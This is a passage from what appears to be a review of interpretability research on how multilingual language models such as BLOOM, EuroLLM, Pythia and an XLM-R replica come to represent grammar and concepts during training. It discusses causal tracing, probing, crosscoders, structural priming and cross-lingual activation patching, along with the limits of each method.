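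A large indirect effect shows that restoring a hidden state is enough to recover part of the answer, but not that the model needs that state. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested both. In GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward blocks had large effects, and cutting them out of the restored run removed much of the recovery. In Qwen models, early attention blocks had the largest effects, but cutting them out barely reduced the recovery. Only a harsher ablation, which zeroed the blocks' output over five consecutive layers, supported the first test's finding that attention was important.

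### Why early traces mislead

Researchers often divide the indirect effect by the total loss of probability, so that they can compare models or prompts:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose they trace the same fact at a late and an early checkpoint, with these hypothetical results for one hidden state:

| Checkpoint | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Indirect effect | Share of loss recovered |
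|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Early | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 67% |

The hidden state looks more important at the early checkpoint, although its effect there is only a fifteenth as large. The early model gives *Ottawa* a probability of only 8 percent on the clean prompt, so there is hardly any recall to locate. Noise lowers that probability by 0.03, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. If the restored probability were 0.01 higher or lower, the share of the loss recovered would lie between 53 and 56 percent at the late checkpoint, but between 33 and 100 percent at the early one. At a checkpoint where noise doesn't lower the probability at all, the denominator is zero or negative and the share is meaningless.

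A normalized trace could therefore make a fact appear to have a fixed location in the network before the model has learned it, or to move between layers when only the noise has changed. It is safer to report all three probabilities and normalize only once the clean probability is clearly above the corrupted one.

Studies of finished models mostly avoid the problem by tracing only facts that the model gets right. This works less well for studying a model throughout training. Even for the finished EuroLLM-9B, Fierro and colleagues had 2,332 usable facts in English but only 42 in Japanese, so they left Japanese out of their analysis of that model. An early checkpoint might have too few usable facts in every language, and the set of usable facts would change from one checkpoint to the next.

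*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* uses both the raw change in score and the normalized measure at eight checkpoints of BLOOM's 1.7-billion-parameter version. The normalized measure was noisier over training than the raw change. Small denominators may be part of the reason, but the normalized measure also isolates a narrower contrast, between the two competing endings.

### Facts in the same layers

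Schut and colleagues traced facts about capital cities in English, German, Dutch and French. In Aya-23-35B, the effects were concentrated in similar layers regardless of the prompt's language, and the other models they tested generally showed the same pattern. Fierro and colleagues also found very consistent traces across languages in each of their three models.

This way of comparing languages is somewhat approximate. The same country name may be one token in English and three in Dutch, so Schut and colleagues needed rules of thumb to line up the positions. Models are also more confident in some languages, so suppressing the answer in those languages requires more noise.

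Finding a fact in similar layers for English and Dutch doesn't necessarily mean that the languages share a representation, because one layer can hold a separate version for each. Schut and colleagues therefore also mixed the hidden states of the English and Dutch prompts in varying proportions. Accuracy generally stayed between the English and Dutch levels, which is better evidence that the representations are compatible.

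Neither result shows how the facts ended up there. As with *cat* and *chat*, the languages may have shared a representation from the start, or separate representations may have merged later. Each language may also have developed its own version in the same layers, because a model has to combine the tokens of a name before it can retrieve anything about the thing named.

A study of Pythia shows how much a finished model can conceal. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used unfinished sentences that mention one name once and another twice. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be *Mary*. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred *Mary* to *John* in only 32 percent of such prompts, well below chance. The researchers replaced the hidden states at the second *John*, in three layers, with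 those from a prompt that had a different name there. They measured the score of the right name minus that of the repeated one:

| Checkpoint | Unchanged | After patching | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.953 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −4.123 |

The same intervention helped the early model and badly harmed the finished one. Random vectors of the same length had almost identical effects, so the reversal came from destroying the information at the second *John*, not from importing another name. At step 2,000, some attention heads were already copying the repeated name to the output, but the head that later suppressed it was almost inactive. Dahiya and Blondin closed 35 percent of the gap to the finished model's score by putting that head's final weights into the step-2,000 model. Tracing only the finished model would have shown that the second *John*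 was useful, but not that it had once been harmful.

Most of the causal evidence on acquisition comes from patching and ablation. For example, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues patched concepts between prompts in different languages at successive EuroLLM checkpoints, and the LMU researchers swapped layers and scaled parameters to study translation. Other researchers use crosscoders to identify features shared by several checkpoints, then intervene on those features. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) ablates neurons linked to syntax by zeroing them at four stages of exposure to a second language, and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random selections of neurons. No published study appears to have run causal tracing, with noise and restoration, across the checkpoints of a multilingual model.

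### Readable first, causal later?

If a representation can be readable without being used, it might become readable during training before it affects the model's output. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) looks for this lag in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It tests them at eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four kinds of task with controlled answer choices.

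Xun compared three measurements. The first was how well a probe separated the two classes of examples, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second applied the same scale to the model's own answer scores. For the third, Xun added a vector of length 1 to the hidden state in the direction that the probe had learned, and measured the change *e* in the answer score. Random directions provided the comparison:

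$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of random directions. Xun counted values between −2 and 2 as no effect.

Probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onward. The models' own answers improved much more slowly, from 0.52 to 0.91 in the largest model. Pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It hurt performance in four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, and helped only in the largest model at step 8,000 (*z* = 2.49). That benefit had disappeared by step 16,000.

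Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal, but the study doesn't measure this lag in training steps, because the probes had already reached their ceiling at the first checkpoint, there was no step-0 baseline, and a lasting causal effect never appeared. Xun instead compared the order in which the measurements reached certain milestones, and the probe came first in all 11 cases counted. This is weak support for the conclusion, because Xun used the order of the milestones to select those cases from 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task.

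The effects were also tiny. None exceeded 0.016, while the noise floor was 0.029 and 0.033 in the two largest models, so the one helpful result is below the noise floor. The relative strength of the push also varied during training. In the largest model, a vector of length 1 was about 26 times the typical value along the probe's direction at step 1,000, but less than half the typical value at the end. Xun tried other strengths, but still found no effect in the 43 null cases. A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2 gave results in the same direction, but counted only as "weak" under rules Xun had set in advance.

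A more basic problem is that the model may use the information along a different direction from the probe's. By the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's own answers scored 0.97, so the relevant information was clearly reaching the output, yet pushing along the probe's direction had no effect. The null results show that the probe's direction is a poor way to control the model, not that the model doesn't use the information.

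He and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence, but for a different lag, between when information becomes readable inside the model and when it shows in the model's output. Besides the step-0 baseline, they tested probes that saw only the prompt's tokens, and these probes stayed near chance on the main verb test. The results of their experiment with the output layer's learning rate may not hold for larger models, because the output layer holds about 42 percent of the parameters in the small models they trained, compared with about 10 percent in Pythia-1B. They also ran each setting only once.

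## When does a model learn each language's grammar, and when do languages start to share it?

Blevins and colleagues gave the first detailed answer in 2022, using the 39 checkpoints of their XLM-R replica. They trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden states for four tests. In the three grammar tests, the probes predict each word's part of speech, whether two words have a direct grammatical link (as *cat* and *sleeps* do in *The cat sleeps*), and what that link is (here, *cat* is the subject). In the inference test, they predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

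For each test, the researchers recorded when during the model's training a language reached 98 percent of its best score. To measure transfer, they trained the probe in one language, tested it in another and recorded when that pair reached 98 percent of its best score.

| Test | Milestone within a language | Average milestone for transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Links between words | by step 20,000 in every language | step 115,000 |
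| Parts of speech | usually within one checkpoint of links | step 200,000 |
| Types of link | after links and parts of speech | step 209,000 |
| Inference | after step 100,000 in most languages | step 274,000 |

The order held within 12 of the 13 languages that had data for every test. English-only models also learn syntax before inference. For transfer between languages, the order held on average, but only 21 percent of individual language pairs followed it.

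A probe trained on French works on Japanese only if the hidden states encode parts of speech in a similar way in both languages. The gap between the two columns suggests that the replica first encoded each language's grammar in a form a probe could read, and only later made these encodings similar across languages. But the 98 percent milestone marks the end of an improvement, so transfer could have begun early and risen slowly. There is also no step-0 baseline, so the untrained model might already have been close to the milestone. The inference results are weak because the best scores within a language were between 54 and 63 percent, and random guessing would score 33 percent.

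Some languages transferred much better than others. Probes trained on English or Italian worked well on most languages. Probes trained on Japanese worked well on Japanese but poorly on other languages, and probes trained on other languages worked poorly on Japanese. Transfer could also depend on direction, as with Korean, which was a worse source than target for parts of speech but a better source than target for links between words. Languages with syntax similar to English reached 95 percent of their best score sooner on link types and text prediction, which may mean that English helped the model learn them.

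### Where the grammar went

Blevins and colleagues also probed the inner layers in a few languages. To summarize where a skill was located, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its probe score:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, s_\ell}{\sum_\ell s_\ell}$$

where $s_\ell$ is the score at layer ℓ. This average fell by up to 2.79 layers for link types and 2.49 for inference, in a network with 12 layers. The last layer became readable early, and the lower layers caught up later. Transfer moved down too, by about one layer on average, although the lowest layers often stayed much worse at it than the middle and upper ones.

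For many languages, the final checkpoint's last layer scored lower than that of earlier checkpoints. The languages with the largest drops differed between tests, so a shortage of training text in some languages doesn't explain the pattern. Blevins and colleagues suspect that a hundred languages were competing for limited capacity. But the best inner layer beat the last one by an average of 7.6 percentage points on link types and 2.9 on inference, so at least some of the knowledge that seems lost from the last layer has moved to other layers.

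### Sudden drops in BLOOM

If a model handles plurals the same way in French and Spanish, the same parts of its hidden states might encode number in both. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) tested this on three sizes of BLOOM in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*. For each language, a probe selected the 50 neurons (single positions in the hidden state) that were most informative about a feature, such as number, gender or part of speech. The overlap between two languages is the share of those 50 neurons that they have in common.

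Some overlap occurs by chance. Two random sets of 50 positions out of *d* share 50²/*d* positions on average. That is 2.4 positions, or 4.9 percent, in the 560-million-parameter model (*d* = 1,024) and half as much in the 1.7-billion-parameter model (*d* = 2,048). This may partly explain why the smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training.

Wang and colleagues expected overlap to rise steadily, but it did so only in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, for which they had just four usable checkpoints. In the 560-million-parameter model, overlap fell to almost nothing at step 600,000. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, it fell similarly at step 400,000 but later recovered. At both points, transfer from English to other languages was mostly at chance level, and performance in English also fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more likely to pass through bad configurations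 of weights during training, but they say the checkpoints may also have been saved incorrectly.

There is good reason to suspect such an error. Wang and colleagues found three pairs of BLOOM checkpoints with different step numbers but identical contents. They excluded these files, so the duplicates can't have caused the drops, but their existence shows that the published collection contains mistakes. Wang and colleagues also examined the finished version of the smallest model, which provides stronger evidence. In that version, number and gender had the highest overlap of 11 grammatical features, and even tense averaged 15 percent overlap across layers. Either the model collapsed near the end of training and recovered before it finished, or the file for step 600,000 is defective.

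They cite the XLM-R replica as a precedent, but its decline was much milder, varied by language and was partly confined to the last layer. A simple check would be to compare the suspect checkpoints' prediction loss with the loss that BLOOM's developers logged at those steps. Until someone does this, the drops are poor evidence that models lose shared grammar during training.

Across language pairs, overlap correlated with transfer at 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the model and task. Suspect checkpoints where both collapse make this correlation look stronger. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had no collapse and still gave correlations of 0.57 for inference and 0.53 for parts of speech, so the link doesn't depend entirely on the collapses.

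### Following individual features

Overlap between positions is a coarse measure, because one position can contribute to many features. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed individual features with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to describe the hidden states of several checkpoints with a single list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. For a given token, let $x_c$ be the hidden state at checkpoint *c*. The crosscoder computes

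$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^c$$

where *f* lists the strength of each feature, ReLU sets negative values to zero and $\hat{x}_c$ is the reconstruction of $x_c$. Training makes the reconstructions accurate while penalizing active features. Separate feature lists for each checkpoint would be hard to compare, but here feature 500 is the same item on the list for all of them. What differs is its decoder vector, the column of $W^{c}_{\text{dec}}$ that the feature adds to the reconstruction for checkpoint *c*.

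The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of these vectors for two checkpoints:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{(2)} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{(1)} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{(2)} \rVert}$$

where $d_i^{(1)}$ and $d_i^{(2)}$ are the decoder vectors of feature *i* for the earlier and later checkpoint. If their lengths are 0.2 and 0.6, the ratio is 0.75, so the feature is mainly present in the later checkpoint. A ratio near 0 means that it has disappeared, and one near 0.5 that it has persisted.

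A feature can have a long decoder vector and still be irrelevant to grammar. Bayazit and colleagues therefore replaced the lengths in the formula with each feature's estimated effect on the choice between a correct and an incorrect verb form, such as *is* and *are* after *The farmer*. They tested the new ratio by removing features one at a time in two English models. It correlated at about 0.95 with the relative damage at the two checkpoints, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for the length-based ratio.

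In Pythia-1B, accuracy on verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. At 1 billion tokens, many of the features with the largest effects responded to particular word pieces, such as *-ists*. Later features responded to whole classes of words, such as prepositions or nouns formed from verbs. New features kept appearing long after accuracy had leveled off.

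Bayazit and colleagues compared three checkpoints of the multilingual model, the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. None of these is the suspect checkpoint from step 400,000. The table shows how the effects of some features on English and French agreement were divided among the three.

| Feature responds to | Languages | 6B | 55B | 341B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verbs | English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
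| Plural nouns | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| The word *that* | English | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Relative pronouns (*that*, *que*) | Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Names | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that features for single languages gradually merge into shared ones. A separate comparison of checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens supports this. A feature for the English word *that* had an effect at both checkpoints, while one for relative pronouns in five languages had an effect only at the later one. But the plural-noun feature doesn't fit this conclusion, since it covered six languages at 6 billion tokens and had almost no effect by the end of training. The researchers also could not identify a function for five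 of the six features specific to the final checkpoint. Finally, a crosscoder cannot show merging directly, because it only shows one feature fading and another growing, which could happen without the first turning into the second.

Bayazit and colleagues also identified the ten most important features for number agreement in each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese had moderate overlap after 6 billion training tokens, slightly less after 55 billion and much more after 341 billion. Accuracy was about the same at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, so sharing increased without much visible benefit on this test.

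Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation features. Bayazit and colleagues attribute this to more complex agreement, since a Hindi verb sometimes agrees with its object. Their method may also have contributed. They trained the crosscoder on text that was 35 percent English and 2 percent Hindi, so its features may describe Hindi grammar less well. They also examined only one middle layer.

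### Can a Dutch sentence prime an English one?

Psychologists can test for shared grammar by observing behavior. In structural priming, people who have just encountered a sentence tend to reuse its structure. A bilingual speaker who hears the Dutch for *The cook shows a hat to the boxer* becomes more likely to say *gives a hat to the swimmer* in English rather than *gives the swimmer a hat*. Many psychologists take this as evidence that the two languages share a representation of the structure.

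Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, applied the test to 16 small models, which paired English with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. After a prime sentence *p*, they calculated the probability of the English version with *to* relative to the alternative:

$$P_N(\text{to} \mid p) = \frac{P(\text{to} \mid p)}{P(\text{to} \mid p) + P(\text{no to} \mid p)}$$

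The priming effect is this value after a prime with the same structure minus the value after a prime with the other structure. If the values were 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the effect would be 0.1. Because the test uses the model's own predictions, it shows that the prime's structure affects the output.

Each model trained on one language for 64,000 steps, then on either a mix of both languages or only the second for another 64,000. Arnett and colleagues saved checkpoints every 10 steps just after the switch. The model that learned English and then a mix with Dutch showed no priming before the switch, but showed a stable effect within 600 steps, after only 4.9 million tokens of Dutch. In the model that started with Dutch and then added English, priming appeared as scores jumped on BLiMP, a test of English grammar.

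This result is compatible with the XLM-R replica's, although transfer there seems far slower. Arnett and colleagues recorded when an effect first appeared, whereas Blevins and colleagues recorded when it was nearly complete. The bilingual models had also learned the basics of one language before training on the other began, while the replica learned a hundred languages from scratch. A model can apparently connect a second language to existing grammar very quickly.

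It is less certain that the connection is abstract structure. A model that has learned that Dutch *aan* corresponds to English *to* might assign *to* a higher probability after a sentence containing *aan*, even without a shared representation of the whole construction. The Spanish and Polish passives used have similar cues, such as the equivalents of *by*. Greek is a better test of this because it marks the passive on the verb and has a different script. Greek passives primed English ones, though priming was generally less robust for Greek and Polish than for Dutch and Spanish.

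### Why English is easier to prime

When the models learned a mix of languages in the second half of training, sentences in the first language primed English in every experiment, but English significantly primed the first language in only two of five. Studies of people have found a similar asymmetry and usually explained it by the order of learning, because priming tends to be stronger from a first language to a second. But English was the second language of most participants, so the asymmetry could also come from English itself. Arnett and colleagues reversed the order in their models, and priming into English was still stronger. They suggest this is because English depends more on word order than languages such as Polish and Greek, which mark grammatical roles with word endings.

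Another explanation they raise is that the models may have been trained on more English than intended, because web text in other languages often contains some English. Indeed, English loss fell faster during the supposedly Dutch-only phase than Dutch loss did during the English-only phase.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* makes contamination a less likely explanation. Its researchers filtered out sentences that mixed languages, removing about 48 million from the Indonesian data alone. They still found stronger priming with English as the target than with any of ten other languages, although the English and non-English tests came from different collections.

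Their primes were translations of the correct test sentence, so any effect could come from meaning and vocabulary as well as structure. Primes with the same structure but different words did little better than unrelated sentences. Arnett and colleagues' results are better evidence for shared structure because their primes were not translations of the targets.

### How a first language shapes English grammar

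*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence* tested whether a model's first language affects how it learns English. The researchers trained models with 15 different first languages, introducing English at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of 64,000 and keeping the first language in the training data throughout. They compared each model with an English-only model and counted the grammar questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

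When English was present from the start, the bilingual models' extra errors were only weakly related to how much the first language's syntax differed from English syntax (a rank correlation of 0.37 in size, not significant). When English was introduced at step 48,000, the correlation was 0.74. Models that were introduced to English later also saw less of it, but translated primes had less influence on English when a control experiment mixed the same amounts of text from the start, so the order of learning has an effect separate from the amount of English.

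The researchers then looked for "grammar neurons", the 5 percent of units in each component that most reliably responded more strongly to correct English sentences than to incorrect ones. They compared these units between models that started from the same random weights but learned different first languages. If models with similar first languages represent English grammar in similar places, a German-English model should share more grammar neurons with a French-English model than with a Japanese-English one.

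Syntactic distance did not correlate with the number of common neurons when English was present from the start. When English was introduced at step 16,000, the correlation was −0.23, and it stayed near that level for later starts. English-only models trained with the different tokenizers showed no correlation, so the tokenizers are an unlikely cause. The effect is small, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in ranks. The reported significance is also overstated, because the 105 language pairs come from only 15 languages and are not independent.

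Setting the grammar neurons to zero reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for random units. The model was therefore using them, but it kept most of its grammatical ability without them. The comparison also concerns English in different models, so it doesn't test whether one model uses the same neurons for German and English.

When the researchers added a translated prime, the effect of zeroing units was linked to syntactic distance only for attention units. They conclude that attention carries the first language's influence into English. The architecture partly explains this result, because only attention can move information from the prime to the later English sentence.

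### English changes early too

A second language influences more than grammar. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They examined where English concepts fall on scales such as red to white. For instance, *wedding dress* might lie nearer to red in a bilingual model than in an English-only one.

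Two separately trained models can encode the same thing in different directions, so the researchers first rotated one model's hidden states to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then compared 1,000 other concepts on 50 scales. For each scale, the disagreement between models *a* and *b* is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n} \big| \langle x_w^a, u^a\rangle - \langle x_w^b, u^b\rangle \big|$$

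where $x_w$ is the vector for concept *w*, *u* is the direction of the scale in that model and ⟨ ⟩ is the dot product. From this they subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models with different random starting weights.

The remaining difference was above zero at the first saved checkpoint (step 500, after about 17 million tokens) and at every later one. It was largest, on average, in the middle layers and close to zero in the vectors that enter the first layer. It persisted whether the researchers matched the amount of English or the total length of training, and whether or not the models read the same English documents.

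This shows that a second language affects English almost from the beginning, but not that the two languages share anything, because languages that compete for the same weights would also disturb each other. No comparison could match both the amount of English and the length of training, and each bilingual condition had only one random start. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the differences change what the models write.

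### Verb agreement in finished models

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* examines the result of this learning in 29 languages and five model families. In 24 of the languages, the verb ending depends on the subject, as in Spanish *meto* ("I put") and *metes* ("you put"). In four others, including Chinese, the verb doesn't change in the tested cases. English adds an ending only in forms such as *she puts*. Within each model, the researchers patched every attention head and correlated the resulting grids of effects between languages.

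Languages with verb endings had strongly similar grids, even when they were not closely related. The grids were most similar when the measure isolated the contrast between two endings, and less similar when it captured any increase in the correct ending's score. Languages without such endings had less similar grids. English resembled the inflecting languages more when the verb needed an *-s* than when it didn't, which suggests that the shared heads are specifically involved in agreement. Heads that mattered in two languages also tended to attend to the same parts of the prompt.

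The study's design may make the languages look somewhat more alike than they are in ordinary text. Every prompt was a translation of the same template, which names a verb, asks for its present tense and gives a pronoun. The researchers kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Their main comparison also ignores whether a head raises or lowers the score of the correct ending, so a head with opposite effects in two languages counts as similar.

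The study's analysis of training can't show when in the first 10,000 steps this similarity arose. Wang and colleagues found that the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM's files for steps 1,000 and 10,000 are identical, as are those for steps 250,000 and 300,000, so the study's eight checkpoints probably contain only six different sets of weights.

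## Do concepts start out separate in each language and merge later?

A model that learns English and Spanish together could first store *house* and *casa* separately and only later build one representation for both. Riemenschneider and Frank argue in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* that concepts do merge this way. In their account, a model has too few parameters to store every concept separately in dozens of languages, so training pushes it toward a shared version that takes up less room. They build on a theory that neural networks first fit their data and then compress it, discarding details irrelevant to the task. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested for the same sequence with a causal method and found little sign of an early stage in which concepts are separate.

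### Languages become harder to tell apart

Riemenschneider and Frank first tested how well a linear probe could identify the language of a text from a model's hidden states. For each language, they took the hidden state of one random token from each of 100 sentences and trained the probe on 80 of these states. In BLOOM-560M at step 1,000, the probe identified the language well at every layer. At step 400,000, its accuracy in the first layer was only 57 percent. Accuracy rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered to about its earlier level in the last layers, which have to produce words in a particular language.

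The dip in the middle layers fits the compression account, since a shared concept needs no language label. The large drop in the first layer is harder to interpret, because a token there has barely been combined with its context. Holmström and colleagues could still identify the language from every layer of the finished BLOOM models, so the information had not disappeared. Their test had fewer languages to choose from, and a probe with only 80 examples per language may miss information that a better-trained one would find.

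### Neurons that respond to earthquakes

Riemenschneider and Frank tracked 200 concepts, each a word sense such as *earthquake* or *joy*. For each, they collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contain the concept and 1,000 that don't, then machine-translated them all. They then looked for expert neurons, meaning neurons in the feed-forward blocks whose activity predicts whether a sentence contains the concept.

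They scored each neuron by ranking the sentences from its highest activation to its lowest and computing the average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k \in K} \frac{n_k}{k}$$

*P* is the number of sentences with the concept, *K* is the set of ranks at which they appear, and $n_k$ is the number of the top *k* sentences that contain the concept. If two of five sentences mention an earthquake and they rank first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A perfect expert scores 1. A neuron whose activation is unrelated to the concept scores about the share of sentences that contain it, which is between 0.09 and 0.50 here.

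A concept's experts in a language are the 500 neurons that score highest for it in that language. Late in training, two languages shared on average about 83 of a concept's 500 experts. BLOOM-560M has roughly 100,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. Most of the shared experts were in layers 10 to 17. At step 1,000, experts were concentrated in the first layer, where a neuron can detect little more than the word itself.

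The exact level of overlap is uncertain because the Spanish sentences were translations of the English ones. Both sets contain the same names and topics, so a neuron that responds to *Japan* might count as an earthquake expert in both languages. Five sixths of the experts still differed between the two languages at the end, so the merging was far from complete.

Riemenschneider and Frank also trained their own 257-million-parameter model on 16 languages, saving it at every training step that was a power of two. By step 512, its experts showed a clear division between languages written in Latin and Cyrillic script, and related languages had begun to align with each other. In this model, sharing began among similar languages while dissimilar ones were still far apart.

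### Spanish neurons that produce English

Riemenschneider and Frank then used the experts to steer what BLOOM-560M writes. They set the 500 Spanish experts for a concept to their median values in Spanish sentences about it, gave the model an empty prompt and generated 100 texts. They did this for all 200 concepts at each checkpoint and used a detection program to identify the language of every text.

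At step 1,000, the model produced mostly punctuation. At step 10,000, it wrote mainly Spanish, with some English, Portuguese and Chinese. By step 100,000, it wrote mainly English. At step 400,000, the text generated from the Spanish earthquake neurons was in English and began with strong earthquakes in Japan. The neurons still encoded the topic but no longer determined the language.

This is the best evidence for the compression account's sequence, because it tests what the neurons do. The switch to English means less than it may seem to, since a model with an empty prompt has to write in some language and English is the most common one in BLOOM's training data. Swahili also doesn't fit the sequence well. Neurons found from Swahili text never produced much Swahili at any checkpoint, so there was no visible Swahili-specific stage, though the model may have been too weak in Swahili to write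 it.

### Language and meaning in a larger BLOOM

Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, found a similar trend in BLOOM's 7.1-billion-parameter version. They used 100 Bible verses in nine languages, averaged each neuron's activation over a verse and compared the resulting vectors by their cosines. If *s* is the average cosine for a type of pair, their two scores are

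$$\text{language score} = s_{\text{same language, different verse}} - s_{\text{different language, different verse}}$$

$$\text{meaning score} = s_{\text{different language, same verse}} - s_{\text{different language, different verse}}$$

Over training, the language score fell and the meaning score rose. Anisotropy can't easily explain both changes, because pushing all cosines closer to 1 would shrink both differences.

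Zeng and colleagues also found a "key region" for each language, the neurons that contribute unusually strongly to the similarity between texts in that language. These regions shrank during training. To test whether the finished model used them, they switched the regions off and measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | Rise in perplexity, own language | Rise in perplexity, other languages |
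|---|---|---|---|
| English region | 3.2% | 22% | 3–5% |
| Indonesian region | 3.1% | 1,498% | 3–6% |
| Arabic region | 9.4% | 309% | 47–109% |
| Random neurons | 10% | – | 10–13% |

The English and Indonesian regions are clearly specific to their languages. Zeng and colleagues say the same of the other regions, but switching off the Arabic one harmed every language far more than switching off random neurons did. However much merging takes place, the finished model still has neurons that matter mainly for one language.

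### Putting a mill in place of a skirt

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested for shared concepts by moving a concept between languages inside the model. For example, EuroLLM might get a prompt with five example translations from Estonian to French, followed by *seelik*, Estonian for "skirt". The correct answer is *jupe*, but the researchers want the model to answer *moulin*, French for "mill", without changing the prompt.

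They first run separate prompts that translate the word for "mill" between other languages, for example from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. In each run, they store the hidden states at the last token of that word and then average them over all the language pairs:

$$\bar h_\ell(\text{MILL}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b)\in S} h_\ell^{\,a \to b}(\text{MILL})$$

*S* is the set of source language pairs, and $h_\ell^{\,a \to b}$ is the hidden state at layer ℓ when the model translates from language *a* to language *b*. During the Estonian–French run, these averages replace the hidden states at the last token of *seelik* from layer 10 upward.

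If the model now writes *moulin*, the average must contain a representation of a mill that the model can turn into a French word, even though no French or Estonian went into the average. If each language stored the concept in its own way, the average would be a mixture that the model could not turn into French.

The researchers ran this test with 256 pairs of nouns at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. The target prompts asked for English, Chinese or Russian. There were three kinds of source prompt:

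- In the mixed setting, the average came from many pairs of languages that EuroLLM was trained on or, in the case of Cantonese, that closely resemble one. It never included English or either language of the target prompt. For French to English, this left 42 pairs.
- In the English copying control, the source prompt asked the model to repeat an English word. English makes up half of EuroLLM's training data for most of the run, so its concepts should be well developed.
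- In the same-pair setting, source and target prompts used the same two languages and differed only in the concept.

They compared all three with an ordinary translation of the source word without patching. They also checked the whole word, because the first token can be right even when the full answer is wrong, as when *organ* turns into *organizer*.

### Little sign of a separate stage

For most language pairs, patches from the mixed setting worked at least as well as ordinary translation from early in training onward. This is strong evidence for shared representations, although patching has the advantage of skipping the step of understanding the input word. That is why it helped most visibly with Swahili. EuroLLM was not trained on Swahili and could hardly translate it, but it could often produce the right English word once a patch had replaced the Swahili one.

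If English concepts had formed first and other languages had joined them later, the English control should have started working long before the mixed patches did during training. When the target language was English, the control did start out ahead, but the mixed patches were not far behind. When the target was Chinese or Russian, the mixed patches did as well as the control or better. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific concept spaces do not strongly precede shared ones.

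The same-pair setting supports the same conclusion, since it did no better than ordinary translation and sometimes did worse. But comparing it with the mixed patch isn't entirely fair, because the mixed patch is an average over dozens of prompts, which removes much of the noise, while the same-pair patch comes from just one language pair. Körner and colleagues also suspect that traces of the original word survive the patch.

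Languages with a larger share of the training data connected better to the shared space. Patching improved results most for output in English, less for Chinese (3 to 4 percent of the data) and least for Russian (2 to 3 percent). Word frequency also mattered. The model produced common words correctly early on, but almost never got some rare ones right. For the rarest words translated from French and Spanish, patching caused more errors than ordinary translation did.

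In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, its developers made the parallel text more varied, cut web text from 77 to 46.6 percent of the data, and raised the share of high-quality sources such as books and Wikipedia from 9 to 34.4 percent. Ordinary translation then improved, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues suggest that the new parallel text was responsible, but because all these changes came at the same time, EuroLLM's checkpoints can't show which one improved translation.

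### What the errors looked like

Native speakers checked by hand all the patched outputs in English and Chinese, and those for 111 concepts in Russian. More errors were close to the target than completely wrong. The model might write *dress* for *skirt* or *drink* for *liquor*, and it chose words that were too general more often than words that were too specific. In Russian, many answers had the right word in the wrong grammatical form. The patches therefore conveyed part of a concept before they reliably produced the right word. In the final phase of training, exact matches increased while the number of synonyms stayed about the same, so the representations may have become more specific.

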